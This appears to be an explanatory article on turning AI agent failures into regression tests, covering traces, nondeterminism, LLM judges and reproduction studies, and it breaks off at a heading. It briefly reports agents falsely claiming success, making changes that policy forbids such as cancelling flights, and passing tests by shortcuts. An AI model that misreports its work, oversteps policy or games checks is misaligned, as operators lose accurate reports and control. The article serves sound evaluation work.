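# Turning AI agent failures into regression tests and development feedback

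## What it means to turn an agent failure into a test

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses what to do next and acts by calling tools to do things like look up information, edit files, send emails or issue refunds. Companies use agents for customer service, research and programming, and the agents sometimes make mistakes. Programmers have long dealt with mistakes in software by writing a small test that fails because of the mistake, changing the program until the test passes, and then keeping the test, called a regression test, so that they notice if the mistake returns. This method needs some changes to work for agents, mostly because an agent may act differently when it gets the same request twice. Developers who adapt it get tests for the next version and a collection of known failures to learn from.

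### Agents, runs and traces

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The rest of an agent is the scaffold, meaning the code and prompts around the model (many papers call it the "agent harness"). The scaffold assembles the model's input, carries out the model's tool calls, returns the results, retries when a service does not respond, and eventually ends the run. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scaffold of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. When an agent fails, the fault may lie in the model, the scaffold, or the way they fit together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together.

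In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent with two tools, one that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up order 4821, which cost $39, then calls the refund tool with 4821 as the amount, so she gets $4,821 instead of $39. The shop's developers then give the same agent the same request 20 more times, starting afresh each time, in a test copy of the shop where no real money moves. The agent refunds the order number again in 6 attempts and refunds $39 in the other 14.

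Each of those attempts is a run, which is one try by an agent at one task, from start to finish. A trace is the stored record of a run. It contains the model's outputs, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tool results, in the order they occurred. An incident is a failure that somebody observes in real use. The kettle refund is an incident, but the six later failures are not, because the developers provoked them.

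A trace is worth keeping because the agent's last message is poor evidence of what happened. The shop's agent might end with "Your refund is on its way", which would be true but wouldn't show how the agent handled the request. Anthropic also distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment after the run. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the test should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

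### The routine in ordinary software

If the shop's refund system were a conventional program with no model in it, and a programmer had mixed up two variables, the repair would follow a standard routine. A developer reads the complaint and writes a test in three parts, called arrange, act and assert: set up an order with number 4821 and price $39, call the refund function, and require that the amount equals 39. She runs the test before changing the program to check that it fails, because a test that has never failed may have nothing to do with the bug. Then she corrects the variable and checks that the test passes. She also runs all the older tests, in case the correction broke something else. She adds the new test to the old ones, and the whole collection runs again whenever anybody changes the program.

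SWE-bench Verified applies the same double requirement to coding agents. It gives them real bug reports from open-source Python projects and counts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the tests that passed before.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of testing in similar terms, as verifying that a system behaves as its makers intend and keeps doing so as the code changes. The routine achieves this with little effort because ordinary code usually does the same thing when given the same input. A single failure therefore shows that the bug exists, and a single pass after the fix shows that it is gone, at least for that input. If the test fails again later, somebody changed something. When a program depends on an outside service that might be unreliable, developers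 replace the service with a "mock", a stand-in that always gives a fixed reply, to keep the test predictable.

### What breaks when the program is an agent

The shop's agent got the refund right in 14 of 20 runs. If that is close to its true rate, a developer who writes the test and runs it once has about a 70% chance of seeing it pass even though the bug is still there. A single pass after an attempted repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents from recorded runs, lists several causes of this variation. A model's output can differ between runs even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to make the model always pick the most likely next word. Retries and routing can change how many times a step runs, and tools may read outside data that has changed since the failure. *Chronicle* concludes that running an agent again cannot by itself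 turn an incident into a repeatable test. That is right if a test must give the same result every time, but developers can also run the agent many times and estimate its failure rate, the probability that a given version fails a given test in one run. They then need statistics to judge whether a lower rate is due to a repair or luck.

Changes in outside data are easy to underrate. Once the shop has paid out $4,821, the record for order 4821 contains a refund. An agent that gets the same complaint the next day sees that record and may correctly decline to pay again. The failure would then disappear even though the developers had fixed nothing. The model can change too, since many teams rent it from another company. Hasan and colleagues give an invented example of a home assistant that used to turn on the lights whenever somebody complained that it was too dark to read. After an unannounced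 update to the underlying model, it sometimes offers to turn on a lamp and waits for an answer. The team had edited nothing, and its tests could not detect the change because they expected exact strings.

For the conventional program, only 39 counted as a pass, but the agent might refund $39, offer a new kettle, or ask for a photograph first, and any of these might be acceptable under the shop's policy. Each test therefore needs a check, which can be a rule, a program or a second model, to decide whether a run passes. The check has to accept good answers that its author did not think of. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen. The company advises judging what an agent produced and being wary of requiring a particular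 sequence of tool calls.

The advice has an exception that matters for anything involving money. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, a post on a personal engineering blog, gives the example of an agent that looks up an order, issues the refund and writes a good closing message, but never verifies the customer's identity. The sequence of steps is part of the shop's policy here. A check of the payment alone will pass this run, and a developer has to read the trace to find the missing step.

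Finally, it may be unclear what to repair. The mistake with the order number could come from a prompt that never explains which field holds the price. The fault could be in the refund tool, which accepted an amount larger than the order was worth. The scaffold might cut long lookup results short and lose the price before the model sees it. Or the model may be prone to this confusion, and further training could change its weights, the numbers that determine its output. More than one repair might work.

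Anthropic ran into a version of this problem with Claude Research, a system in which one agent assigns searches to several others and combines what they find. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, recounts the episode. Users complained that the system missed readily available information, and the team could not tell whether it wrote bad queries, chose bad sources or had trouble with its tools. The team located the failures only after adding tracing to the live system.

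Part of the old routine still works for agents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) applies mocks to agents by replacing the model's replies with scripted ones, so that a test of the surrounding code gives the same result every time. This works well for a bug in the scaffold. It does not help with the refund case if the model is at fault, because the refund amount in the test comes from the script instead of the model. The paper also acknowledges that its evaluation is qualitative, so it does not measure how much such tests improve development.

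### Testing for new abilities and for old ones

Developers use capability tests to find out whether an agent can do something it has so far done badly or not at all, and regression tests to check that it still does what it used to do. Anthropic recommends that capability tests start with a low pass rate, which leaves the team something to work towards, and that regression tests stay close to 100%. A 40% pass rate on a new set of hard tasks may therefore be good news, while a 90% pass rate on tasks the agent handled last week probably means something has broken.

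Whether a test is a capability test or a regression test depends on the agent's history, so the same test can move from one group to the other. Anthropic says capability tests "graduate" once the agent passes them reliably, and the team then runs them continually to catch any decline. A test made from an incident usually starts somewhere in between. The shop's agent, for example, already issued correct refunds most of the time, but not consistently. The refund test is a target until the agent is repaired, and then it becomes a regression test, where another failure would be a sign that the problem has returned.

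It is useful to keep the two scores separate. If they are added together, a release that gains ten new tasks and loses five old ones looks like an improvement of five, even though customers who relied on the old ones are worse off.

### From incident to release and back

When an agent fails in real use, its developers learn of the incident from a trace or a complaint. They write a test that recreates the situation and checks what the agent does, then reproduce the failure to confirm that the test detects it and to estimate how often it occurs. Next, they change the prompt, a tool, the scaffold or the model, and run the new test along with the older ones to decide whether the change fixed the failure without breaking anything else. After releasing the new version, they watch it in use and repeat the process when another failure appears.

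*Evaluating AI Agents in Production* sets a strict rule that for every production failure a team diagnoses, it should save the trace, a label, a test set entry and a check. This seems a sound default, though a team with thousands of complaints will have to choose among them.

### How many teams do this

Many more teams can look at their agents' failures than test for them before a release. LangChain, which sells tools for building, tracing and testing agents, ran a public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received 1,340 responses. Its *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 89% of respondents' organisations had some form of observability, or a way to see what their agents do in operation. Only 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls, which a developer needs to work out what went wrong. 52.4% ran offline tests, which use a prepared set of tasks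 before release, and 37.3% scored their agents' behaviour in live use.

Among respondents who already had agents in production, the share with step-level tracing was higher, at 71.5%, and 22.8% did no evaluation. These figures probably overstate how common tracing and evaluation are across the industry. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology and 49% at firms with fewer than 100 people, and people who answer a survey by a seller of tracing tools are more likely than most to care about tracing.

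Academic researchers found that formal testing was less common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams behind 20 deployed systems and surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had systems in production or in a pilot phase. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. In the survey, 74% said that people check the agent's outputs, but only 31 respondents answered that question. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

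Neither report gives a figure for teams that turn incidents into tests. The closest evidence comes from the interviews, where four of the five teams with a test set had built it from existing material such as logs, support tickets and earlier test cases. Four teams out of 20 is a tiny sample, and logs and tickets contain plenty besides failures.

Without tests, it is hard to tell whether a new model improves a product. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, in which 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and at 70.4% developers did the testing as a side task.

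Public code provides evidence that doesn't rely on developers' own accounts, though it excludes private company code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests, but only 49.7% had any evaluation of the agent's behaviour, benchmark or simulated attack. Even the conventional tests tend to miss what distinguishes agents from other software. In the ten widely used agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, existing tests ran on average 44% of the lines of code that depend on the model's output. Hasan and colleagues studied 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications and found prompts in only about 1% of the tests, although most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed adapt their agents mainly by rewriting prompts.

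## Choosing failures and writing the test case

Developers often start with a set of complaints, several of which may describe the same fault. Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough at first because changes early in an agent's development tend to have large effects, but mature agents need larger and harder sets to reveal smaller effects. For products already in use, the guide suggests looking for failures in the bug tracker and support queue, and giving priority to those that hurt users most.

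### Grouping and ranking incidents

Incidents belong together if one repair would probably fix them all. Grouping them by what the customer saw is easier, but it mixes different faults. In an example from *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a report is missing, and the agent may have either failed at a difficult calculation or finished it and stopped before saving the file. *ProbeAgent* sorted 961 agent failures by cause, and the 264 in the broad category "incomplete" fell into 163 different groups.

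Developers can also merge too many failures. Huang and colleagues link pairs of failures that seem to share a cause, and a chain of such links can join failures that have little in common. When they dropped a rule about how similar a group's members must be overall, 650 of the 961 failures ended up in one group. A developer sorting complaints should therefore compare a new one with the whole group, not only with its closest match.

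Suppose three of the shop's customers received too much money. Two were sent their order number as a dollar amount, and the third was paid the right amount twice because the payment service was slow and the scaffold resent the request. The double payment needs a different repair, so it gets its own test.

The groups then need ranking by how much harm each incident does and how often it happens. If the agent refunds about $4,000 too much five times a month and gets customers' names wrong 400 times a month, the refund errors come first. Complaints are a poor guide to frequency. Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems, and a customer who receives $4,821 for a kettle may not complain. The shop can count excessive refunds more accurately by comparing refunds with order prices.

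### Stating what the agent should have done

Anthropic says a good task is one where two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. The kettle complaint does not meet this standard yet, because one support manager might accept an offer of a new kettle while another would insist on a refund. The shop has to settle its policy before anyone can write the test.

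Experts may disagree even when there is a written policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 runs from τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of runs, but on whether it had complied with the policy in only 65%. A meeting to align their criteria raised agreement on policy compliance to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. "Refunds $39 on order 4821" is therefore a better requirement than "follows the refund policy".

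The agent also needs to know everything the check requires. Anthropic describes tasks in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench whose instructions called for a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the check covered only one location. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a stated score but got credit only for exceeding it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

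Next, the developer cuts the input down to what still triggers the failure. If the original conversation includes ten messages about delivery times, for example, she removes them and runs the agent again. If the failure still occurs, she leaves them out. A shorter test costs less to run and makes the cause easier to find. She needs a batch of runs for each cut, because an agent that fails 30% of the time will pass five times in a row about 17% of the time.

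Tidying the tool results in a test case can remove the condition that caused the failure. In one retail run that Im examined, a second model had to approve the agent's changes to orders. It rejected a valid change five times because the code passed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status came at character 950. A test with a short order record would not have reproduced that failure.

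### Reference solutions and opposite cases

A reference solution is a known way to do the task that passes the check. It shows that the task is possible and that the check accepts at least one right answer. The check must also fail on the faulty version. A single run of that version would seldom confirm this, because the shop's agent usually passes, but the developer can apply the check to the end state of a recorded run that failed. Huang and colleagues add a control in which the agent does nothing, and the check must fail there too. This would expose a check such as "no refund above $39", which passes when the agent does nothing.

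Faulty checks can distort a score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published scientific results. A researcher at the company found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results that could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The company does not say how much of the gain came from the grading and how much from the scaffold. It advises developers to suspect the task first when a strong model fails it many times without a single success.

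A test for one failure can lead developers to cause the opposite failure, so Anthropic recommends testing for both. When it built web search for Claude, it needed the model to search for things like the weather but answer "who founded Apple?" from memory. A test set containing only questions that needed a search would have rewarded a model that searched for everything. The team wrote tests of both kinds, and still had to revise the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right.

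The shop's finished test might look like this (all details are invented):

```
TEST      Refund the price, not the order number

The test starts with a fresh test copy of the shop and the customer logged in. Order 4821 is for one kettle, priced at $39.00, that arrived 3 days ago and has no earlier refund. The lookup tool returns the whole order record in the same layout as in the live shop.

POLICY    For a broken item, the customer chooses a refund of the
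          price or a replacement. Claims close after 60 days.
          Items under $50 need no photograph.

REQUEST   "My kettle from order 4821 arrived broken."
          Answer to any question or offer: "I'd like my money back."

The test passes if, within 10 replies from the agent, the database contains exactly one new refund, for $39.00 on order 4821, and no other order or payment has changed. Any other result is a failure, including no refund.

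RECORD    Every amount that the agent sends to the refund tool.

The test case has three controls. The test must fail on the database as the incident left it, with $4,821 paid, and on the database after an agent that does nothing. It must pass on the reference solution, which looks up order 4821 and refunds $39.00.

OPPOSITE  A. Order 1899, a broken laptop, price $1,899.00.
CASES        Correct refund: $1,899.00.
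          B. Order 4822, a kettle that arrived 2 years ago.
             Correct refund: none.
```

The fixed answer deals with the managers' disagreement. The agent may offer a replacement or ask a question first, but the customer wants her money, so every acceptable run ends with the same payment. Opposite case A catches crude repairs, such as a $100 limit on refunds or a rule that blocks any amount equal to the order number. It could not detect the original mistake, because its refund amount and order number are the same. Case B would catch a prompt that made the agent give refunds too readily.

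### What each kind of check misses

The refund test checks the database, but developers have other options.

| Check | Use in the refund test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State of the database | One new refund of $39 on order 4821 | A rude or false message to the customer; a skipped step |
| Tool arguments | The refund tool receives 4821 and 39 | A payment that did not go through; a valid solution with another tool |
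| Model as judge | A model reads the trace and applies written criteria | A wrong amount or forbidden action in a smooth conversation |
| Human | A support manager reads the trace | Faults that a tired or hurried reader overlooks |

Ordinary code is well suited to checking databases and tool arguments because it gives the same result every time. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever possible, but they still have to test the right thing. Its guide includes an illustrative refund test whose database check requires the refund to be "processed". On its own, that check would pass a refund of $4,821. A separate check that limits the amount in the tool call to $100 would catch that error, but an agent that used the order number as the refund amount would still pass both checks on order 64.

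Recording the tool arguments is useful even when the database determines whether the test passes. If the developers change the refund tool to reject amounts above the order's price, the agent might send 4821, get an error message, and then send 39. The customer receives the right refund and the test passes, but the recorded amounts show that the model still confuses the two numbers.

A judge is a language model that reads a trace and decides whether the run passed. Judges are useful for checks that are hard to code, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. They seem much less reliable at deciding whether an agent made the right changes to the database. Im scored 2,160 runs with both the benchmark's own database comparison and a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini. When the judge scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison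 on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the database comparison.

The human labels suggest that the error was usually the judge's. In 11 of the 120 labelled runs, the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a flight when the policy did not allow it. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy document. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the labellers had found fully correct. The exact figures may not carry over to other agents, because 11 runs is a small sample and the two labellers were Im and a colleague.

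Im also tried a simple rule, without a model, that checks whether the database changed when the task called for a change and stayed the same when it didn't. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes but missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. It would also miss the kettle refund, since a refund was due and the agent paid one. The full database comparison agreed more with the human labels overall, but it marked 9 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures.

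Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic pass/fail verdict flagged none. This was partly because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the verdict, which failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, did not answer or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so nearly all its notes about shopping carts and order confirmations went under brand voice. The judge rarely caught wrong prices because it did not compare the quoted price with the cart.

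Human reviewers also miss defects. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two reviewers separately read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and 7 of those had real defects that one reviewer had overlooked.

Other studies found much better judges. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate mobile phones, had people check a judge on 100 runs, one narrow criterion at a time. The judge agreed with them 95.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges notes on what each task required, took a majority vote over several verdicts, and reached a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 against a human rater. However, extra information does not guarantee an accurate judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell successful runs from runs in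 which the agent wrongly claimed success. On τ²-bench, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification.

The judges that did well answered narrow questions, and the hardest test used runs that looked successful. The refund incident also looks successful, so a judge would be a poor choice for checking whether the amount was right. When a developer does need a judge, Anthropic recommends using a separate one for each criterion, letting it answer "Unknown", and regularly comparing its judgments with those of human experts.

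### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

Suppose an agent fails in 2% of runs, and a judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are failures, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 good runs. The judge therefore flags 67 runs in total, for a reported failure rate of 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the flagged runs are good.

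If the developers then eliminated the failure, the judge would still flag 5% of runs. The real failure rate would have fallen from 2% to zero, but the reported rate would have fallen by only about a quarter. The distortion is smaller for common failures. At the shop agent's 30% failure rate, the same judge would report 30.5%, because the failures it missed would nearly cancel out the good runs it flagged. This kind of judge therefore becomes less useful as the agent improves.

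In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, a judge checked 855 cases for breaches of confidentiality. According to the study's reference labels, it caught 61 of the 62 breaches but also flagged 95 cases that contained none. The judge's breach rate was therefore about 18%, compared with a true rate of about 7%.

A developer who knows how often the judge errs can correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang and colleagues take from medical screening:

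true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

In the first example this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. When failures are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the developer believed that the false alarm rate was 4% instead of 5%, she would get 3.1%, and if she believed it was 6%, she would get 0.8%. The correction also can't recover the true rate when the judge flags nothing, as happened with the automatic verdict in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations.

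She can estimate these error rates by having people label a sample of both good and bad runs. Overall agreement with those labels is not enough, because some agreement occurs by chance. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models that compared pairs of chat answers. On one widely used benchmark, about 85% agreement with human experts corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Two models were highly consistent when they judged the same answers again, but were strongly biased by an answer's position in the pair. The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one and twentieth on another. The study did not cover agent runs, but Im found a similar combination of high consistency and low accuracy in judging agents. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*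 is a tool for running such stress tests on a judge before relying on it.

A judge's error rate may also change when the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used the same three judges to evaluate coding agents of different strength. All three were more likely to pass failed solutions from stronger agents than failed solutions to the same tasks from weaker agents. An upgrade might therefore seem to reduce failures partly because the remaining ones are harder for the judge to spot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same concern mathematically and recommends continuing to check a random sample by hand. Its method has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations.

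### Tests that models write

Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent starts with a benchmark task that an agent failed. A model builds a new version of the task, with its own environment, instructions, check and reference solution. The program confirms that the reference solution passes the check and that doing nothing fails it. A separate session of the model then reviews the test for shortcuts, missing instructions and leaked answers.

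If the agent fails the finished test, the model writes an explanation of what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done instead. It then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the subject, the data or the file format. For the kettle refund, the explanation might be that the agent confuses the order number with the price when the order number comes first. A sibling could be a hotel booking in which the reservation number comes before the deposit. ProbeAgent classifies the mistake as a general behaviour of the agent if there are at least three siblings and the agent repeats the mistake in at least two thirds of them.

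Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met that standard and 48 did not recur in any sibling. Another 26 recurred in too few siblings, and 25 had fewer than three siblings. A plausible explanation of one trace is therefore weak grounds for a repair. But an explanation that does not recur may still be right, because ProbeAgent normally runs the agent only three times on each sibling. If the explanation were right and the agent failed 5% of the time, nine runs across three siblings would produce no failures about 63% of the time. At the shop agent's 30% failure rate, that would happen only 4% of the time.

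People who write tests by hand can learn from the drafts this system rejected. Over 1,451 build rounds, the automatic controls rejected 349 drafts, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those controls. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 323 rounds the check did not test the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement that was not in the instructions. A reference solution and a do-nothing run are useful, but someone should still read the check and consider how an agent could pass it without completing the task.

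GPT-5.6 Sol handled the building, reviewing, explaining and judging, so the same blind spot could affect every stage. ProbeAgent also starts from benchmark tasks, and incidents from a live product may be harder to turn into tests.

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in ordinary software. SWT-Bench gives a tool a written bug report and asks for a test that fails on the faulty program and passes on the corrected one. Two tools, each run with two small OpenAI models, produced 994 tests, of which 435 did not do this. Of these, 258 had mechanical problems, such as a broken test environment or misuse of a software library. Another 158 had the wrong input, logic or final comparison. Only 19 resulted from misunderstanding what the bug report required.

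One of the tools, AssertFlip, writes a test that passes on the faulty program and then reverses its final comparison. With GPT-5-mini, 17% of its tests did not work, compared with 39% for OpenHands, a general coding agent. But OpenHands produced more working tests, 282 to 218, because it attempted more. The bugs were in conventional programs that behave the same way each time, so the results are weak evidence about how to judge an agent that fails only sometimes. Agent tests probably have the same mechanical problems, since they also need a working environment and correct calls to the agent's tools.

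Filippelli and colleagues then added a sentence of guidance to each of 11 of the bug reports that AssertFlip had failed on, and 7 of the new tests worked. The guidance fixed all five tests that had a wrong input or a wrong final comparison, but only two of the six that had misused a library. The researchers knew what had gone wrong when they wrote each sentence, so the experiment mainly shows how much a knowledgeable reviewer can help, rather than what the tools can do alone.

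## How often a failure comes back when the agent is run again

The shop's agent repeated its mistake in only 6 of 20 runs, although every run had the same request, the same code and a fresh copy of the shop. Some causes of this variation are settings that a developer can change, but others lie with the company that runs the model or the services that the agent's tools use.

### Sampling and temperature

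A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position the model computes a score for every possible token. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them, which researchers call sampling. The probability of token i depends on its score yᵢ and on the temperature T:

P(i) = e^(yᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(yⱼ/T)

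Suppose the shop's agent is about to fill in the refund amount, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "39", with a score of 2, and "4821", with a score of 1.15. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks 4821 about 30% of the time, and at 0.5, about 15%. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the agent never picks 4821.

A low temperature can therefore hide a failure. If the shop ran its live agent at 1 and its tests at zero, the test would pass every time while 30% of customers with this complaint still got the wrong amount. The test should run at the same temperature as the live agent. Some models do not let users set the temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them.

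Developers can sometimes also fix the seed, a number that determines the sequence of random picks. A fixed seed gives the same text only if the probabilities stay the same, and on a hosted model they may not.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models the same multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any of them. The cause of this variation still exists, although the models tested are now old.

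Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a graphics chip did the same large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, so rounding alone does not explain why the same request gets different replies. The order of the additions also changes, because providers process several customers' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The shop's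 request may share a batch with 3 others in one run and 60 in the next, and the shop can't see or control the batch size.

The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different replies with standard software. When the lab replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

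In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. Such differences have more chances to matter when an agent makes many model calls. If each of 20 calls had a 2.5% chance of coming out differently, about 40% of runs would contain at least one changed call. Many changes are harmless, though. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) cite two studies in which repeated agent runs took different paths early on but did not necessarily end differently.

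A developer who runs an open model on her own machines can remove this source of variation. Atil and colleagues got identical results from a small Llama model on their own chips when they left out the usual speed optimisations. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a local model gave the same output every time when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving open models, have deterministic modes that keep batching but make each reply independent of the rest of the batch. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal per output token, while their own method, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowness may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

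Exact repetition is useful for studying one failure, but it does not measure how often the failure happens. With everything fixed, the refund test would either fail every time or pass every time. Customers word their complaints differently, and the live agent would still get some of them wrong.

### Changes in the model, the tools and the timing

A provider may also replace the model itself. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early case in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Some providers offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, and a developer can request one and store its name with each run. If she uses a general name such as "latest", she can't tell whether a failure disappeared because of her change or the provider's.

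Tools are easier to control, since a developer can replace a live service with a test copy or a recorded result. A fixed delivery date for the kettle would cause a problem, because the shop closes claims after 60 days. Two months later, the agent would correctly start refusing the refund, and the test would still fail, but for a reason unrelated to the original mistake. Specifying that the kettle arrived "3 days ago" avoids this, as long as the test copy recalculates the date for each run.

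Running several operations at once (concurrency) adds variation when their order isn't fixed. If the agent looks up a purchase and a delivery at the same time, either result may reach the model first, so the model's input can differ between runs. A developer can make the test wait for both results and always pass them on in the same order, but should first check that their order played no part in the failure.

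Failures caused by retries can also depend on conditions that a rerun doesn't reproduce. The customer whom the shop paid twice had asked for a refund while the payment service was slow. A rerun with a fast service won't show that failure, so the test has to delay the service's reply. Failed attempts can also affect what the model does next, because they stay in its input. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) identifies 33 bug reports about agents stuck in retry loops and notes that the loops clutter the agent's context and disturb later work.

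### What happened when researchers reran 536 failures

Luan, Yu and colleagues measured how often recorded failures recur in *Repair or Resample?* (2026). They took 200 web tasks from two benchmarks, WebArena-Verified Hard and AssistantBench. One task is to find supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago that sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. They ran each task once with each of three frameworks for building teams of agents (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One). All 600 runs used the same hosted DeepSeek model at temperature zero, and 536 failed.

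Three people independently labelled each failure and marked the earliest step where they could see the run going wrong. A fourth reviewed the trace and made the final decision. The labelled failures form a dataset called SymFail. The first three all chose the same step in 74% of cases, so even with the full trace, people disagreed about where the run went wrong in about a quarter of cases.

For each failure, the researchers then reran the task three times from the beginning. A model judged whether the same mistake had occurred for the same reason at a corresponding point in the run. The failure recurred in 67.97% of reruns, and 41.42% of failures recurred in all three. If every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring each time, only about 31% would have recurred all three times. Some failures must therefore recur much more reliably than others, so a developer needs to measure the rate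 for her own failure.

The team also built SymTrace, which replays the recorded steps before the failing one and then lets the agent continue live. With replay, the same failure came back in 80.78% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 52.43% of cases. Replay reproduced the failure more often than a full rerun did, by 9.8 percentage points when two or three steps came before the failing one (71% of cases) and by 25.7 points when nine or more did.

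Some failures did not recur in replay because the failing step itself ran live. In one case, three identical prefixes led to three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during replay because it had received too many requests. SymTrace also relied on human labels to identify the step where replay should stop, which a developer with a new incident would have to find herself.

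The judge seems to have been reasonably accurate. A manual audit of 72 of its decisions found that 5 were definitely wrong and 3 were uncertain. All 5 errors were missed recurrences, so the true recurrence rates may be slightly higher than reported.

### A clean rerun without a fix

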